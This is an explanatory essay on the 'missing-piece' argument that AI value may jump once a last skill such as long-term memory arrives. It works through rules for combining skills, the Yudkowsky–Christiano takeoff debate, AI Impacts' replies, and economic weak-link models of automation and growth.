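# Complementary Skills and the Missing-Piece Argument for Abrupt AI Progress

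## What the missing-piece argument says

The missing-piece argument holds that the value of an artificial intelligence (AI) system jumps when it gains the last skill it needs. Most useful work draws on several skills at once, so a system that lacks one of them may produce very little, even if its other skills are already good enough. If the argument is correct, AI could look only moderately useful until shortly before it became extremely useful, and governments, employers and workers would have little time to prepare. If skills depend on one another less than the argument supposes, the same technical progress would raise AI's value more steadily, and people would have more warning.

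Suppose a firm gives an AI system the work of a junior accountant. The system reasons well, writes clear letters and knows tax law, but it remembers nothing from previous days. Every morning, someone has to tell it again who the clients are, which draft the director rejected and where the corrected spreadsheet is. After a month, the firm may conclude that explaining all this takes more time than the assistant saves. Now suppose an update gives the assistant memory of past days and changes nothing else. According to the missing-piece argument, the firm would then have a competent junior accountant almost overnight.

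The example has some basis in fact. The AI company Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, wrote of long-running AI systems that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats the company's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. But the example is also a simplification, because real assistants vary in how much they forget. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT already remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

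### Terms

Skills are complementary when improving one makes the others more valuable. *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, an economics working paper, gives a Swiss watch as an example of a product with many strongly complementary inputs. A perfect spring adds nothing to a watch with a cracked gear. A bottleneck is the skill or task whose weakness limits the output of the whole.

An agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools and reacting to results. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, notes and a loop to act in. Papers use the term differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the scaffold and the "harness" as separate parts of an agent, while *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses "harness" to cover prompts, tools, memory and control logic. The broad definition of scaffold used here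 is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

Long-term memory means keeping information from one session and retrieving it in a later one. Short-term memory, as *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes it, holds the current conversation and reasoning and usually disappears when the task ends. Continual learning means improving at work by doing it after deployment, without losing earlier skills. An assistant with long-term memory can report that the director rejected last week's draft. If it also learned continually, this week's draft would be better. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) stresses this difference, describing most external memory systems as passive stores for looking things up. It concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

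### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Valuable work needs several skills together, and a system that lacks any one of them produces little.
2. Leading AI systems already have the other skills at a good enough level, and one is missing.
3. Neither people nor software can cheaply make up for the missing skill.
4. The missing skill will arrive after the others, and within a short time.
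5. Therefore the value of AI systems will rise suddenly when it arrives.

Long-term memory and continual learning are the usual candidates for the missing piece. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names both but says that a dozen different factors could turn out to be the missing piece. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) says that without well-managed memory, agents cannot develop the continuity that colleague-like work requires.

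A small missing component can be enough to cause abrupt progress if the rest of the system is already in place. *Missing gear for intelligence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes this argument from the idea that intelligence has a "secret sauce" that some future breakthrough will reveal. The wiki also describes a more general version, the payoff threshold, in which a system becomes much more useful once it passes a certain point, whatever kind of improvement got it there.

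Test results partly support the premise that only one skill is missing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored AI models on ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that year, scored 57% overall. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers warn that even a system scoring 90% overall would have a form of "amnesia" if it scored zero for memory storage. But GPT-5 also earned less than half marks for working memory, visual processing and speed, so memory storage was not its only serious weakness.

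### Jumps in skill, in task success and in value

Abrupt progress can mean different things. One is a jump in a component skill, such as the assistant's score on a recall test rising from 0.1 to 0.9 between one version and the next. Another is a jump in success on whole tasks, such as the share of monthly accounts the assistant completes correctly from start to finish. A third is a jump in economic value, which is roughly what the firm would pay to have the assistant.

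A jump in one of these quantities does not guarantee a jump in another. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group sceptical of most arguments for abruptness, gives the example of boats. They may improve smoothly for years until a slightly better one reaches the next island. The review also gives the reverse example of nuclear weapons, which brought a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness. In the office, a firm that will not let the assistant work unsupervised below 95% success gains little when success jumps from 7% to 66%.

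A discontinuity is an advance well above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts measures its size as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, gained at once. By that measure, chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years in 2007. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on which quantity the trend describes.

### Rules for combining skills

Whether improving one component skill improves the work depends on how the skills combine. Let each skill have a level between 0 and 1, written s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Three simple rules cover the range of possibilities.

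- **Average:** success = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n. Strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another.
- **Multiplicative rule:** success = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ. This fits a task in which every skill has to work, a failure in any of them is fatal, and the failures are independent of one another.
- **Weakest-link rule:** success = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Improving any other skill has no effect.

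If the office assistant scores 0.9 for reasoning, writing and knowledge but 0.1 for memory, its average is 0.7, its product is 0.073 and its weakest link is 0.1. Raising memory to 0.9 lifts the average only to 0.9, but it lifts the product to 0.656 and the weakest link to 0.9, both nine times their earlier values. If each measure had previously been rising by 0.05 a year, the same update would count as four years of progress on the average and nearly twelve on the product.

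Under the multiplicative rule, the gain from improving one skill depends heavily on the others, because it equals the improvement in that skill times the product of the rest. If memory rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other three skills are at 0.9, the success rate rises by 0.8 × 0.729, or about 0.58. If the other three are at 0.5, it rises by 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.1. The better memory still multiplies the weaker assistant's success rate by nine, but only to about one in nine.

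Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the weakest link as points on one scale, the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more heavily still. As p falls without limit, only the weakest score counts. (Economists describe a similar range with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another.)

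GPT-5's ten ability scores have an ordinary average of 58 out of 100, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. Fourati then simulates a model that differs from GPT-5 only in memory storage, where its score is 30 instead of 0. The average rises to 61 and the geometric mean to about 55, and the large rise in the geometric mean looks like strong confirmation of the missing-piece argument.

Much of that rise is an artefact of how the calculation handles GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the calculation substitutes a tiny positive number, and the choice of number determines the starting point. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 for memory storage, its geometric mean would already have been about 39. The simulation also assumes a rule for combining skills, so it cannot show that real work follows one.

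### Skills that improve one after another

The last skill looks less special when all the skills start at the same level than it does in the single update to the office assistant. Suppose four skills start at 0.5 and a different one rises to 0.9 at each stage. In a second history, all four rise together by 0.1 at each stage. The average follows the same path in both histories, so anyone who tracked only average scores could not tell them apart.

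| Stage | Average, both histories | Product, one at a time | Weakest link, one at a time | Product, all together | Weakest link, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1125 | 0.5 | 0.1296 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2025 | 0.5 | 0.2401 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3645 | 0.5 | 0.4096 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6561 | 0.9 | 0.6561 | 0.9 |

When the skills rise one at a time, each step multiplies the product by 1.8, so the fourth skill has the same proportional effect as the first. Only its absolute gain is larger, at 0.29 compared with 0.05, and it accounts for just under half of the total gain. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, success rises in a straight line.

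Under the multiplicative rule, absolute gains also grow when no skill lags behind. When all four skills rise together, the first stage adds 0.07 to task success and the last adds 0.25. A steepening curve of task success is therefore weak evidence that a missing piece has just arrived.

Only the weakest-link rule produces the exact pattern the argument describes, in which three improvements have no effect and the fourth produces the entire gain. Even under this rule, there is no jump if the skills improve together.

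### What a sudden rise in value requires

A sudden rise therefore requires skills to depend strongly on one another, somewhere near the weakest-link end of the range. Ethan Mollick claims that they do in *The Shape of AI*, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, writing that "a system is only as functional as its worst components." His main example, from late 2025, is slide-making. AI models could already summarise a book and plan a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, became good enough to draw each slide as a single picture, and the older abilities could suddenly be used to make better slides, though users could not yet edit them. This is a real case of one improvement making other abilities more useful, but it rests on one user's impressions of a single product.

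The argument also requires that only one skill is lacking, and that this skill improves late and quickly. If two of the assistant's four skills stand at 0.1, supplying one of them raises the product only from 0.008 to 0.073, and the firm will hardly notice. Speed matters even under the weakest-link rule, because success can rise no faster than the lagging skill. If memory improved steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over eight years, success would rise by 0.05 a year, without a jump. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something like this for continual learning, with early versions soon, human-level ability perhaps five to ten years later, and no runaway gain for the first company to make progress. Early results for memory also look partial. Rijo (2026), in *Agent memory*, reports that adding it raised agents' scores on an internal Anthropic test by 39%, which is useful but far less than the ninefold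 rise in the example.

Finally, the argument requires that the missing skill have no easy workaround. Suppose the firm asks its assistant to keep a diary and read it each morning, and the diary works as well as a memory at level 0.6. Success rises at once from 0.073 to 0.437. When real memory arrives at level 0.9, it multiplies success by only 1.5, because the diary has already provided most of the gain.

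People can also fill a gap. Mollick describes a project in which an AI system reproduced and updated twelve medical reviews in two days, which would have taken about twelve work-years by traditional methods. The system could not email researchers for unpublished data, so the work could not be fully automated, but a person could handle those cases and the project still saved most of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more skeptical of such substitutes, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that feeding a model a very long record of past work is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also warns that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. The better the substitute, the smaller the gain from adding the missing piece.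 If the diary works only at level 0.2, real memory still multiplies the assistant's success by 4.5.

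## The argument from analogy and the first replies to it

The missing-piece argument predates the AI agents it is now applied to. Its early proponents could not measure how skills combine in a machine, so they argued by analogy with brains, engines and bombs, and their critics replied with other analogies.

### The last gear

In December 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky listed several reasons why AI might improve abruptly, including one from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet humans can do vastly more. Yudkowsky took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added."

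Yudkowsky admitted at the time that this was a weak hint. Natural selection cannot build most of a machine, leave a gap and fill it later, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. Yudkowsky concedes, in a passage reproduced on Issa Rice's wiki, that the change in evolution "can't literally be a 'missing gear'". Yudkowsky's guesses about what changed include a brain better able to model and control itself, and more curious individuals. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, offers a different explanation, in which one improvement led to another until the total difference was very large.

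Engineers do not face evolution's constraint. A company can spend years improving an AI model's reasoning and writing while the model has almost no long-term memory. This difference makes a last gear more likely in AI than in evolution, but it also makes the chimpanzee comparison poor evidence for one.

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of the book *Superintelligence*, gave the idea a more general form. Bostrom writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

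rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress can speed up because optimisation power rises or because recalcitrance falls, and a late insight could make recalcitrance fall sharply all at once. If programmers take a long time to find one key idea, Bostrom writes, the AI might go from below human level to far above it "without even touching the intermediary rungs" once they find it. There might be little warning, and Bostrom compares the search for AI to a journey through dense jungle, where the finishing line may be in a clearing a few steps ahead.

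Bostrom also describes an AI with two parts, one using specialised techniques and the other reasoning generally. The system performs as well as the better part. Suppose the specialised part scores 60, while the general part starts at 20 and gains 10 points a year. The system's score stays at 60 for four years, then rises by 10 a year with no increase in effort. Progress can stay hidden this way, but the example doesn't involve a missing piece. The score never jumps, and the two parts are substitutes, whereas under the weakest-link rule the worse part would determine the system's score.

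Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to a missing piece. A system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks, because the books and the computing power would already be there. Bostrom adds that reading so much would be little use to a reader who forgot the early entries before reaching the later ones. In 2014, however, memory looked easy to provide, and Bostrom thought an AI system would probably have enough.

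In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of the chapter from the same year, one participant asked why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of the internet, since reading would have helped it much earlier. Developers usually make easy improvements as they go. According to another comment, a late key insight is conceivable, but such insights seem rare on a large scale, and the same argument would apply to any project. The objection about reading has held up well, because modern language models learned from huge amounts of text long before they could do most human work.

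The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives a more recent version of the argument. It suggests that poor long-term memory and continual learning may be holding AIs back in a way that never hindered humans, and that something may "click" once developers fix them. The supplement says that nobody knows what carried humans over their threshold, which could have been communication, abstract thought or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough. Nobody can therefore say how close AI is to a similar point. The supplement adds that the book's main argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on thresholds. Thresholds matter because they would leave less time to react.

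### The locomotive without pistons

A reader discussing a later debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, summed up Yudkowsky's view with an analogy to a steam locomotive. A locomotive missing its pistons or a critical valve provides no power, though people can push it at perhaps 1 km/h. Once someone fits the missing part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. It never travels steadily at 20 km/h, because people cannot push it that fast and a working engine soon goes faster.

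The comparison separates the power a machine supplies from the power people supply to it. A firm might report that its AI assistant produces good accounts even though its staff do much of the work by remembering the clients, finding the files and correcting the errors. The quality of the accounts would then be weak evidence of how close the assistant was to working alone.

But a locomotive without pistons is an extreme case because its output is zero, as it would be under the multiplicative rule if one skill were completely absent. Many AI systems already do a lot of useful work. The system in Mollick's medical-review project saved most of the time the work would otherwise have taken, even though it could not email researchers. Real steam engines also improved in stages, starting as pumps too weak to move their own weight.

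### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. The better system would then replace something nearly as good. In the office example, the firm would have an assistant with patchy memory before it had one with reliable memory.

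Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", but it is slow only by comparison. A takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% that Christiano takes as the starting point. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

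Yudkowsky objected that similar ingredients need not give similar results. An earlier AI might contain 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one without having 95% of its intelligence. The table shows why the rules for combining skills matter. It compares three systems with twenty components each, all slightly short of perfection in different ways.

| State of the twenty components | Average | Product | Weakest link |
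|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteen perfect, one absent | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Nineteen perfect, one at 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky's objection describes a system that lacks a component. Christiano's "slightly worse" AI could instead have a poorer version of every component, and it would then keep a good part of its value even under the multiplicative rule. For memory, a poorer version seems more realistic than none at all, because existing assistants keep notes and remember some details about their users.

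Yudkowsky also gives historical examples. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but earlier nuclear systems produced little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not slower aircraft that could already fly. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. He challenges readers to name a forerunner of Amazon that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today.

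Striking examples like these show that a close precursor can be nearly worthless, but not how often this happens. AI Impacts looked for advances that delivered more than about ten years of past progress at once. When it wrote its review, it had verified only around five, though it knew of several other likely cases and had not finished looking. The Amazon example is also a poor guide to usefulness, because a rival with nearly the same ideas might serve its customers nearly as well and still lose the market.

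Christiano's argument depends on many people trying to build the useful thing. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar point in replying to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson asked how one small project could become better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined, when everyone else was already trying their best.

Christiano also answers the chimpanzee comparison by pointing to effort. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans useful, so those abilities could improve very quickly once selection changed, but AI developers constantly try to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky replied that this does not explain away the human case, in which a fairly small genetic change opened up many new abilities at once. If such changes are possible, AI developers might find one too. Neither side identifies a single component that made the difference,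 so their exchange provides little evidence about whether AI lacks just one.

*Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, restates the case for sudden progress, predicting that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly. Today's language models learn largely by imitation. The essay claims that for a system that does not, becoming relevant at all is only slightly easier than becoming superintelligent. A reply to the essay suggests that developers might mix the new method with existing language models, which would make progress smoother.

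That reply uses a premise of the missing-piece argument against its conclusion. If the other skills are already good, even a poor early version of the missing one is worth having. Suppose the office assistant's memory rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while its other three skills remain at 0.9. Under the multiplicative rule, the assistant's success rate triples, from 0.07 to 0.22. The firm would notice the improvement long before the assistant's memory was good.

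### Lending a skill to a person, or to a machine

AI Impacts considers a version of the argument that it calls "uneven skills". To replace a person at a task, a machine needs a minimum level of every necessary skill. By the time its worst skill reaches that level, some of the others may be far better than a human's. For example, when self-driving cars become safe enough to drive everywhere, they may already be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly when these cars become common.

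AI Impacts replies that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare. It also points out that machines seldom have to replace people all at once. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate while they steer. Because the person supplies what the machine lacks, the machine's strengths become useful before it can do the whole job, which leaves a smaller gain for when it can.

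AI Impacts concedes that this does not work for every skill. If a computer is fast but cannot drive safely, for example, nobody can combine its speed with a human's steering.

The concession is important for office work because human help can bring large gains early and still leave a jump in speed for later. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and an AI system can do nine-tenths of it in nine minutes. If a person has to spend an hour on the rest, the job takes 69 minutes, almost nine times faster than before. If the system then learns to do the last part at the same speed, the job takes ten minutes, nearly seven times faster again. Similarly, a person can brief the assistant every morning on yesterday's facts, but the assistant then has to wait for the briefing.

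AI Impacts also discusses the idea that a machine's value jumps when it becomes slightly better than a human. It replies that people differ in ability and that machines overtake them at different tasks at different times. It allows for a possible exception when an employer must choose between the person and the machine. A junior accountant's job comes close to this case, unless the firm can split the work between the person and the machine.

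### Guns and the cost of crossing a threshold

AI Impacts argues that even if a small technical improvement brings a large payoff, the value people get for their money may not jump. In its example, guns can fire bullets at 100 metres per second and would become a hundred times more useful at just over 500. Manufacturers could charge up to a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so they would be willing to make it even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed might jump when the new gun appeared, but buyers would pay much more for the improvement. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

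One question on Issa Rice's wiki is whether the argument assumes that people can find the threshold in advance. It seems to need some such assumption. If no manufacturer knew that 500 metres per second was special, none would spend extra to reach it, and the first to reach it would gain a windfall. AI companies know that better memory would be valuable, but they may not know how good it has to be before an assistant can work unsupervised, or whether more spending will produce the idea they need.

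Guns also differ from software in that every fast gun might be expensive to make, whereas a company that has developed a new AI skill can copy it cheaply. Competition could then lower the price and give customers much of the gain. AI Impacts answers a related argument about copying with the example of a new audio player, which can spread to many machines at once but on each machine replaces a player that was only slightly worse. This answer works only if a slightly worse version already exists, so it depends on Christiano's argument.

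### Crude bombs and slow vaccines

Some defenders of the sudden view accept that early versions will be crude. In the discussion of the locomotive, one agreed that the first general AI systems would look pathetic beside later ones, and compared them to the first nuclear bombs. Nuclear weapons have improved enormously since 1945, but the first ones could already destroy a city. How a prototype compares with its successors does not determine how much it changes the world. The impact of the first bombs depended on nuclear physics, and the impact of the first general AI systems will depend on facts about computer science.

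This is a good answer to anyone who expects the first version to be harmless because it is crude, but it does not show that memory will work like a bomb. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to more than one. Nobody has found a comparable number for memory in an AI system. AI Impacts also counts nuclear weapons as evidence for its own side, because of their cost. The two uses of the example are compatible, because a weapon can be very expensive and still change a war.

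A jump in ability can also do little for the economy if something else is causing the delay. Yudkowsky, who thinks AI could become powerful very suddenly, argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little because design is no longer the main obstacle to using it. For similar reasons, he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He therefore expects less economic warning than Christiano does, and less economic gain beforehand.

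Analogies can disprove sweeping claims. The nuclear pile shows that an almost complete system can fall well short of its full effect, and the driver with a navigation computer shows that a machine can be useful without every skill. Neither comparison can show how much an accounting assistant would gain from better memory. That depends on how good its other skills are and how much of the gap people already fill, both of which researchers can measure. AI Impacts says it would take the uneven-skills argument more seriously if there were a pattern of abrupt jumps in other technologies that it had overlooked, or special reasons to expect one in AI even with people and machines working together.

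## Economic models of tasks that depend on one another

Economists use equations to model the kind of dependence that the early AI debate illustrated with locomotives and bombs. They divide work into tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and can calculate how much output rises when one task improves. Most of these models assume that people do whatever machines cannot, so an economy still produces a great deal when its machines can't do every task.

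### The O-ring theory

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components. It exploded because the temperature at launch caused one of them, the seals called O-rings, to malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to introduce a theory of work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. For a product that needs n tasks, the formula is:

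expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after one worker performs one task. The product of the q values, in the middle of the formula, is the multiplicative rule. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who is perfect 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or one who always reduces its value by 5%.

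Small differences in quality compound. A product that needs ten tasks keeps 0.904 of its full value if each task has a quality of 0.99, but only 0.349 if each has a quality of 0.90. Workers who are 10 percent better at every task therefore produce about 2.6 times as much.

As with the office assistant's skills, improving one task is worth more when the others are already done well. Firms with excellent workers in most positions therefore bid the most for an excellent worker in the remaining position. Kremer shows that workers of similar skill end up at the same firms as a result, so a firm would not normally have one bad worker among nine excellent ones. AI developers have the same incentive to fix a weak skill, but they cannot hire the missing skill from a competitor.

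Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. This assumption is less likely to hold for software, because a firm can run an AI system many times and keep the best result if checking the results takes little effort.

The theory fits several facts, such as that incomes differ enormously between countries and that secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks. Kremer accepts that each could have other causes. The facts make the multiplicative rule plausible for some kinds of production, but they do not show how strongly the tasks in an ordinary job depend on one another.

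### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure that dependence with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). The lower it is, the less one input can make up for another. If n equally important tasks have outputs Y₁ to Yₙ, a standard formula for total output is:

Y = [(Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ)) / n]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the generalised mean again, with p = (σ−1)/σ. When σ is near 0, the scarcest task determines output, as under the weakest-link rule. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and when σ is very large it becomes the ordinary average.

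The case of σ = 0.5 is easy to work by hand, because the formula reduces to the harmonic mean:

Y = n / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

Suppose a firm has ten tasks, each with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. If machines then do five of the tasks for free and in unlimited quantity, the terms for those tasks fall to zero and total output rises to 10/5, or 2. If machines do nine of the tasks this way, output is 10. In general, automating a share b of the tasks multiplies output by 1/(1−b), so automating 99% of them multiplies output by 100.

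The gains are small for a long time because the remaining tasks still limit output. The share of the remaining constraint removed by automating one task rises from a tenth when ten tasks are left to half when two are left. If the firm automated ten percentage points of its original tasks every year, output would grow by 11% in the first year and by 100% in the ninth. In the tenth year the last task would be automated and output would have no limit, which is impossible for a real firm.

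This pattern resembles the missing-piece argument, but it depends on the pace of automation. If machines took over half of the *remaining* tasks every three years, output would double every three years, with no acceleration. The last few tasks bring an abrupt gain only if machines take them over about as quickly as they took over the earlier ones.

The result also depends heavily on σ and on what the workers do next. If they stay at their old tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−b))^(σ/(1−σ)). If they all move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ).

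| Elasticity σ | 50% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers stay | 99% free, workers stay | 50% free, workers move | 90% free, workers move | 99% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 13 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1,000 | 1 million | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |

When σ is near 0 and workers do not move to other tasks, automating even 99% of tasks raises output only a little, and nearly all of the gain comes from automating the final task. As σ approaches 1, the gain from making even one task free grows without limit, because that task's output can grow forever. The office assistant's gains are modest under the multiplicative rule, which also corresponds to σ = 1, because a skill level cannot rise above 1.

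Moving the workers to the remaining tasks multiplies output by a further 1/(1−b), whatever the value of σ. If ten people do ten tasks and machines take over nine, all ten people can do the last task and produce ten times as much of it. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, treats the speed of this movement as important for growth. The faster workers move, the weaker the bottleneck. By default, the model lets workers move without friction, which is optimistic because a laid-off accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician.

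### Estimates from weak-link models

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has long studied growth in economies with complementary inputs. His earlier paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, found that combining such inputs with links between industries could easily produce fifty-fold differences in income. In the same model, consumers readily substitute one final product for another. Tasks can therefore be strongly complementary inside a factory even if customers can avoid its products when it has problems.

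Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to AI and set σ at 0.3. They base this partly on studies of how easily machines replace labour, most of which estimate elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because firms also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if computers were plentiful and other inputs were scarce.

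The resulting estimates are small. If machines did all of today's software work in unlimited quantity, American output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3. If they did all cognitive work that could be done on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5. These calculations assume that displaced workers don't move to other tasks, and the table above shows how much that assumption affects the results.

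Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks without limit but can never do the rest, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. At σ = 0.3, output would rise to about 3.6 times its original level. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5%.

They then simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines improve at the pace of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person. That result shows how strongly growth can feed on itself in the model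 once people are no longer a bottleneck, though it cannot be a forecast.

In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or can never do 3% of them. Slow growth during those years would therefore give people almost no advance indication of whether the last tasks will eventually be automated.

Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Someone with a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes Jones as accepting very rapid progress in AI but expecting only modest effects on total growth in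 the medium term.

Many AI researchers expect much more growth, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to weak links. Either side can build its answer into its growth model's assumptions. Autor (2026) points out in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that a model by Davidson and colleagues, which can produce explosive growth, sets σ at 1 within each sector, an assumption that removes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but expects most of them to be things like energy supply. If so, slow improvement in human workers would matter far less than in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

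### Why firms may buy machines in bundles

Economy-wide models explain little about a single job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea of multiplying task qualities together to one worker with a fixed number of hours. Imas explains the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

The worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a constant, a, times the hours spent on it. With the time divided evenly, each task has quality a·h/n. The firm can rent a machine, at cost r, that does one task at a fixed quality θ. If machines take over k tasks, the worker can spend h/(n−k) hours on each of the others, so their quality rises to a·h/(n−k). Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Output rises if:

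θ^k × (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k) > (a·h/n)^n

Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and output is the product of the four tasks' qualities. If two hours' work on a task has a quality of 1, output starts at 1. When a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33 and output to 2.37. A second such machine leaves the worker four hours for each remaining task, which raises their quality to 2 and output to 4. The first machine would raise output even if its quality were only 0.43, because the worker's extra time on the other tasks would more than make up for its mistakes.

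Now suppose renting each machine costs 1.4 units of output. One machine adds only 1.37 units and loses money, but two add 3 units for a cost of 2.8, so the firm should rent two machines or none. As machine quality improves smoothly, the firm goes from renting no machines at a quality of 0.97 to renting two at 0.98, and output jumps from 1 to 3.8.

The firm's profit barely changes at that point, because nearly all of the extra output goes to renting the machines. Whether anyone else sees a sudden gain depends on what the rent covers. If it covers expensive equipment, society also gains little, but if it is mostly profit for an AI company whose software costs little to run, that company's income jumps.

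The focus mechanism is probably weaker in practice than in this example. An accountant who checks a tax return for four hours instead of two will not make it twice as good, and a return that is already nearly perfect can hardly improve. Quality can rise indefinitely in this example, but it has a maximum under Kremer's definition.

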